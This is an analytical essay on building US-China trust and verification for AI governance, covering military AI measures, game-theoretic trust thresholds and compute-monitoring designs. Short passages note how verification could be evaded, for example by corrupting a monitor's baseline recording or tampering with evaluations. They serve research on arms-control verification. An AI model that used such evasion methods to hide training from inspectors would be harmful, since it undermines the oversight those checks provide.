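The members of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue have written jointly about military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson observes that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI failure is to start a crisis. She suggests that the two countries first agree on how to rank the dangers, for example by how soon each technology will be ready for use.

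Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, responds in the same piece with several measures. The two militaries could exchange their principles for testing AI in weapons and sensors, describing procedures but "not code". They could give notice of exercises that use drone swarms and afterwards share what they learned about safety. They could promise never to imitate each other's official messages with AI, and agree on a way to confirm that a message is real. They could also require a person to approve any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea and in the air.

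Kahl admits that military AI is unusually hard to check. The same software can serve military and civilian purposes, and a drone that uses AI looks like one that doesn't. An inspection close enough to tell the difference could expose military secrets.

Some of his measures avoid this problem. Satellites can detect a large drone exercise, so each side could tell whether the other had given notice. A way to confirm messages protects the side that uses it even if the other side is lying. But human approval in routine encounters would be as hard to verify as the promise on military decisions that Bessent described in November.

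Kahl wants the two countries to build on the 2024 nuclear statement by promising not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. A government planning a surprise attack would badly want that ability, so giving it up would be strong evidence of good intentions, if the other side could confirm it. At present, a greedy state could sign the promise and keep developing the ability in secret. The promise might still discourage such work a little, since getting caught would be more damaging after signing.

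Sun proposes extending human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, with Track 2 experts deciding which ones. He also suggests breaking the use of nuclear weapons into steps and looking for the risks that AI brings to each. In his part of the Brookings piece, he warns that human control is often just a formality. The step-by-step analysis could address this if each side described where a person can say no, how long they have to decide, and what information they have that doesn't come from the AI. Experts could do this for an invented country, without describing a real command system.

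Analysts disagree about whether to begin with military AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the 2025 Sandia paper, recommends official talks on military uses because the Trump administration did not want to burden American companies with rules. Sun argued in May 2026 that the two militaries should stick to deepening principles they already share, and that there is more room for practical work on civilian risks. Sun seems right about the first steps, because military promises are hard to check. The Sandia paper's reason has also weakened, since the Center for American Progress reports that in 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of another.

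### Could these exchanges do more harm than good?

One worry is that safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it with a rival improves the rival's AI. The examples of ratings and step-by-step instructions show that this does happen. But the danger varies a great deal by subject. Writing down a common definition of an incident won't improve anyone's models, but sharing ways to draw out a model's best performance might. Where safety and capability are hard to separate, a government has to decide whether it would rather face a rival whose AI is somewhat better and much safer. It probably would if the AI might malfunction near nuclear forces, but it might not if the AI designs weapons.

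A more serious objection is that either side could use the talks to collect intelligence. Some of this is unavoidable, since the purpose is to learn about the other side. The harm comes from experts accidentally revealing secrets and from each side identifying people it could recruit as spies. The experts most exposed to these risks are also the ones the talks most need. Xiao writes that companies and universities have much of the knowledge about AI risks, while governments have the authority to act. Sending officials who know no secrets would prevent leaks, but they may not be able to answer technical questions.

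A new program could start with the precautions that American laboratories took in the 1990s, but few outsiders knew about those when the Cox Report came out. The program could publish its rules and topics from the start, and give a congressional committee everything that the American side handed over. This wouldn't prove that nobody had revealed too much in informal conversation, but it would give supporters evidence to cite in the program's defense.

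The Sandia paper recommends holding the exchanges at American national laboratories, and suggests Sandia's own center. The laboratories know how to protect secrets and have long experience of such meetings. But they also design nuclear weapons, and the accusations of 1999 centered on them, so a meeting there would attract suspicion in both countries. Xiao prefers meetings online or in third countries, where researchers need not fear that taking part will count against them when they next apply to travel.

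The hardest objection to answer is that the safest topics build the least trust. Finishing a glossary would prove about as little as restating an existing policy. Kimmel adds that some governments talk in order to avoid doing anything else. They get a line in a summit statement, look responsible and put off binding rules.

One argument for starting with safe topics is that governments reveal more by how they behave in an exchange than by joining it. They show whether they will admit a failure, send people who know the subject rather than people who read out prepared statements, and keep coming during a quarrel. Safe topics also produce definitions and thresholds that make later conduct easier to judge. This argument is reasonable only if the exchanges move on to harder topics. A dialogue that is still discussing terms after five years has become the kind of talk that Kimmel's skeptics describe.

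### An order for the steps

The exchanges could follow one another in roughly this order, with each step putting more at risk than the one before.

| Step | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|
| Define an AI incident and classify the same imaginary cases | The two sides classify most of the cases in the same way |
| Explain past failures and run parallel exercises | Each side has told the other something unwelcome about its own systems that outsiders could check |
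| Share the method, practice task and threshold of a biological test | Each government has applied its threshold to a model that a company wanted to release |
| Test a downloadable model together | The teams get similar results, and nothing they agreed to withhold has leaked |
| Report failures that stayed inside a laboratory, and test an unreleased model in a secure setting | Several reports have held up against evidence that emerged later |

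The early steps need much less trust than the one half required in the single encounter described at the start. With the same payoffs, a government that would lose only 0.1 if exploited needs a trust of about 0.09, and one that would lose 0.5 needs one third. A government with a trust of 0.10 could therefore take the early steps now, but the last step would probably be too risky. To reach one third, it would have to see the other government perform three acts, such as holding back a valuable model, that are each twice as likely to come from a security-seeking state as from a greedy one. A patient greedy state might perform all three to cheat at the last step, so even then the governments should begin with a single unreleased model and keep the most dangerous material out of the test.

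Deadlines would make stalling harder. The two governments could agree, for example, to finish the definition in six months and to exchange their first accounts of failures within a year. If one side missed a deadline, the other could ask for a new date and see whether its counterpart met it, instead of guessing whether the delay meant a loss of interest.

After a setback, the two sides should move down a step rather than end the exchange. If one government caught the other hiding a serious failure, it would be right to stop joint testing but could keep exchanging accounts of known incidents. A quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs is much weaker evidence of whether a partner is honest about AI, and would not by itself be a reason to move down.

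## Can cooperation go ahead without trust?

Moving from a shared definition to joint tests of an unreleased model could take many years. Some analysts think the United States and China can cooperate on AI without building trust this way, by relying on each side's interest in avoiding a disaster or on checks good enough to catch cheating.

### When a greedy state wants the same thing

With the payoffs given at the start, trust matters because a greedy state gets 2 from exploiting the other side's cooperation and only 1 from returning it. Some dangers reverse that order. Suppose a joint effort to stop terrorists from making a virus with AI is worth 4 to both kinds of state, because an epidemic would reach both. A greedy state then does better by returning cooperation than by exploiting it, so its partner doesn't need to know whether it is greedy.

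In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from shortly before the May 2026 summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings applies this reasoning to terrorists, criminal networks and other attackers outside government. He says that acting against them "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". He proposes nonbinding guidelines on what AI models should refuse to help with, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country.

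Even here, the two sides' interests don't match perfectly. When a government reports attempted misuse, it shows the other side what its companies can detect, and a government that secretly works with criminal hackers will leave them out of its reports. Chan also doesn't extend his argument to military AI, where he thinks neither side is likely to accept binding limits, though Xi may want to talk about it.

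The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest could also lead the two countries to cooperate on the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. It says that serious talks about slowing AI development require only that both sides understand how severe the risk is. China's leaders want above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten their rule. They probably worry more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors than about their own companies.

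That is a good reason for Beijing to talk, but it doesn't mean either side would slow down. On September 8, 2026, Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He may have been wrong about China, but even if both governments feared losing control, each would still want to know whether the other was using the pause to get ahead.

Parallel action avoids this problem because it doesn't require a bargain. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two governments "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants them to share some of what they know about emerging threats and testing for dangerous abilities, while each decides for itself what to do. He would accept some improvement in the rival's AI in return for safety. Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that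 made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The United States could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

Sheehan thinks such talks can build confidence in how well the other side understands the risks, whatever its intentions. Chinese officials who say they test for some danger may be lying, but experts who question them at length can usually tell whether the officials have thought about it seriously. This could ease the fear that a rival is reckless, but it would do much less to ease the fear that a rival who understands AI well plans to use it for an attack.

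Some safety measures make sense for a country only if its rival takes them too, and parallel action can't produce these. Suppose a country loses 3 points by delaying for three months, but its delay makes each country safer by 2 points. Neither would delay alone, because it would end up 1 point worse off. If both delayed, each would gain 4 points in safety and lose 3. They would both delay only under an agreement, and each would be tempted to break it. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

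### How checking can replace trust

Verification can make such a bargain possible. The earlier calculation, in which good inspectors cut the necessary trust from one half to one eleventh, assumed that a greedy state would cheat anyway. But a greedy state that expects to lose the whole agreement if inspectors catch it may decide to comply. On the same payoffs, successful cheating is worth 2 to it, compliance 1 and a collapsed agreement 0. If inspectors have a better than even chance of catching a violation before the state gains from it, the state does better to comply. A government could then sign even if it were certain that its rival was greedy.

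Using a more general model, Coe and Vaynman (2019) also conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that "there is no need for trust" if monitoring is good enough.

How good verification has to be depends on what a cheater could gain. Suppose secretly training a powerful model would give a decisive lead, worth 20 to the cheater and a loss of 20 to the other side. Inspectors would then have to catch more than 95 percent of violations in time to deter a greedy state. If they caught only 90 percent, a greedy state would cheat, so its partner would need to see at least a two-thirds chance that the state wasn't greedy before signing. A government can therefore still need a lot of trust when verification is nearly good enough to deter cheating.

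Catching a violation also has to lead to a response. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defense think tank that is skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If inspectors caught 90 percent of violations but their government acted on only half of those, a greedy state would face a 45 percent chance of losing the agreement by cheating, so it would cheat even at the modest stakes in the original table.

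### What inspectors might learn

Governments limit weapons less often than we would expect if monitoring can do so much. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspection close enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that help the inspecting side in a war. An agreement needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

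Iraq in the 1990s is a stark example of how inspections can threaten the government being inspected. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and the palaces large enough to hide new work were places where he lived. Inspecting the office and the palaces would have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

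A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of greed than it looks. If 70 percent of security-seeking states and 90 percent of greedy ones would refuse a particular inspection, a refusal should lower trust, meaning the estimated probability that the state is security-seeking, only from 0.50 to 0.44.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

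AI data centers are as easy to spot as battleships, but their chips can switch from serving customers to training a dangerous model as easily as a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers. Inspecting data centers also carries an unusual risk, because an inspector who gets access to a model might be able to copy it, while one who visits a missile factory can't leave with the missiles.

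The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. By 1987, negotiators had settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Researchers working on verification are looking for a tool that does the same for AI.

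### What chips and data centers give away

Most proposals focus on computing power. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged which agreements governments could already check and which they might be able to check after five years of serious effort.

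| Agreement | Could governments check it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources toward a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

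The five-year forecast rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. It is still a judgment about hardware that nobody had built.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check how a country uses thousands of chips over several months. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The equipment could eventually give stronger evidence, but cheaters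 could probably get around it until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Several designs from 2026 are meant to protect secrets as well as catch cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device computes short digital fingerprints of all the data that pass through it, and the inspecting country receives only these fingerprints. Its inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and have the operator send the matching original data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

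Each side could watch the device with its own equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. But the device would record only what entered and left the building. It wouldn't directly stop a secret training run inside, and it wouldn't help with undeclared data centers.

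Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips did the work that was declared. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests rerunning samples of the work on two sets of computers, one trusted by each country, and comparing the results.

Another approach is to monitor the electricity an AI chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip and recorded its current while it did permitted work. A program that had learned only from those recordings then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

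The result is impressive for a sensor with no access to the model or its data, but a real data center would be much harder to monitor. With 100,000 chips, the same rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though inspectors could look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm. Kimpson also found that if the operator corrupts the first recording, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong.

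Some things remain very hard to check with any of these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training could make even small clusters of chips useful for a large training run, which would greatly increase the number of sites to monitor. Better algorithms can also make a permitted number of chips more dangerous.

Checking what a finished model can do is a separate problem. MIRI, a research institute that favors an international halt to advanced AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. But it concedes that AI abilities are advancing faster than the tests for them, and that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined government from tampering with an evaluation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature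 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments verify that nobody was running prohibited training, but it leaves the treaty's technical body to develop better ways of monitoring chips.

### Do the two countries have to build it together?

Much of this research needs no contact between the two governments. American engineers can build a network tap, and other Americans can try to defeat it. The designs are public, so Chinese engineers can do the same.

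Contact becomes necessary when one country has to accept the other's equipment in its own data centers. Each will want to take the device apart, choose some of its components and try attacking it before relying on it. Kimpson's method needs recordings from the hardware that inspectors will later monitor, and Harack and colleagues' main scheme needs a data center that both sides have checked. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model, because the American and Soviet governments tried out their instruments on real explosions.

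The first AI trial could be much less sensitive. The two countries could set up a few hundred old chips in a third country, run a public model on them, and take turns hiding forbidden work from each other's monitors. A greedy state would learn how the monitors fail, which could help it cheat later. But both sides would need to know these weaknesses to fix them, and it would be better to find them before an agreement depends on the equipment.

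Experts from the two countries have already begun to work on this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors published on November 24, explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation on AI verification. So the gradualists seem partly right. Verification can replace trust in a rival's intentions, but it probably can't work without some earlier technical exchange. That exchange can be useful even if it never changes what either government thinks of the other.

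### Agreements first, or trust first?

Political scientists disagree about whether trust comes before formal agreements or results from them. Hoffman argues in *Building Trust* that it results from them. In his account, governments fear domination by outsiders and attacks from political opponents at home, and they come to trust each other after making agreements that guard against both. These agreements guarantee each government a voice in joint decisions and offer concessions that placate its domestic critics. He draws his cases from the early American union, the European Community and Middle Eastern talks over shared water.

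An AI agreement along these lines might give Washington and Beijing each a veto over any new limit, and let each keep some program its hawks care about. That would make betrayal less damaging, so the agreement would need less trust at the start. But the American states and the members of the European Community were building common institutions, which is far more than the United States and China want, so the water negotiations are a closer comparison.

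Rathbun (2011), in *Trust in International Cooperation*, argues that trust comes before cooperation. The trust he has in mind is a general belief about whether other people tend to be trustworthy, which is broader than one government's estimate of one rival. People in the same situation differ a good deal in this belief, and so in their willingness to cooperate. He uses this difference to explain why Democrats supported a genuinely multilateral League of Nations, United Nations and NATO more than Republicans did.

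This fits the Purdue experiment, in which some players held back whatever the stakes. It also suggests that a more suspicious president would start with a lower estimate of China's intentions and need more evidence to change it. But Rathbun's cases are international organizations, and leaders who dislike those may still make narrow deals with an enemy, as Reagan did when he signed the missile treaty with Gorbachev. Brundage and Werner think that Trump's transactional style, which emphasizes shared interests over shared values, could make an AI agreement easier.

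Hoffman and Rathbun could both be right about different stages. A leader's general outlook may determine whether a government seeks an agreement, while its protections determine whether trust can grow afterward. If so, people who want cooperation soon should focus more on designing agreements that a suspicious leader could sign than on changing the leader's outlook.

### Is there time for any of this?

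The most urgent objection to gradual trust-building is that AI is moving too fast for it. By the earlier estimate, raising trust from 0.10 to 0.90 would take about 11 acts of cooperation that require little sacrifice, or 3 that require a great deal. According to the United Nations paper, the computing power used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold over three annual exchanges.

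AI systems have also begun to help build their successors. The Center for American Progress cites a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will soon grow faster than people can understand or control them. It calls time the scarcest resource.

This is a serious objection to any plan that puts trust first and restraint years later, but it also applies to verification. The five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues describe would end no earlier than 2030, even if the work had started as soon as their report came out. For the next year or two, cooperation is mostly limited to what self-interest and parallel action can support, along with crude checks such as counting chips, interviewing staff and spying.

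Gradualists can reply that a shortage of time is a reason to start. In a crisis, officials need to know whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, and they can't work these out quickly. Gorbachev could move quickly on seismic monitoring because his adviser Velikhov already knew the right Americans. Just before the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) wrote that there would "never be a good time" for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024.

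A shock could also shorten the process. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as evidence that a severe threat can make rivals cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. This could happen even if neither side trusted the other more. If a near-disaster raised the value of mutual cooperation from 2 to 6 for a security-seeking state, the trust it needed to cooperate would fall from one half to one sixth. A greedy state that was frightened enough might also start to prefer cooperation.

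Vaynman (2026) finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible. States that had relied on informal understandings tend to hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. A new leader in Washington or Beijing could therefore make an agreement more likely even while setting back trust.

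Waiting for a shock would be reckless, though. If a Chinese model helped terrorists kill Americans, Washington might blame Beijing and break off talks. Even frightened governments can agree only to what they are ready to check. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests for that reason, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. If an AI disaster happened before anyone had tested the monitoring equipment, the agreement that followed would probably have a similar gap.

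### How much trust does each kind of cooperation need?

Whether cooperation can go ahead without trust depends on what a greedy partner could gain by cheating and whether the other side would find out in time to respond.

| Trust needed | Kind of cooperation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Parallel safety measures; shared definitions; a hotline; general warnings about terrorists and criminals | A greedy state gains little by cheating, or wants the same result |
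| Some | Reports of failures inside a laboratory; detailed information on misuse; trials of monitoring equipment; limits that outsiders can check and that give a cheater only a small advantage | Each side reveals something useful or relies on imperfect checks, but could survive being cheated |
| A great deal, with the methods of 2026 | A long halt to training more powerful models; joint tests of unreleased models; detailed limits on AI weapons; promises to leave nuclear command systems alone | Cheating could bring a large advantage, and the other side might not notice until too late |

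An agreement can move to a different row. If engineers could show that their monitors worked across whole data centers, a limit on large training runs might need only some trust. It would need more trust if developers learned to train powerful models on small, scattered groups of chips. Limits on weapons will probably stay in the bottom row the longest, because no military wants a rival's inspectors reading the software in its drones.

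Small exchanges can help most in the middle row. A government with a trust of 0.10 can already use a hotline, and no likely number of workshops would persuade it to halt its best models on a promise. But a few honest reports of failures, or a monitoring trial in which neither side tampered with the equipment, might lead it to accept a limited agreement it would otherwise refuse.
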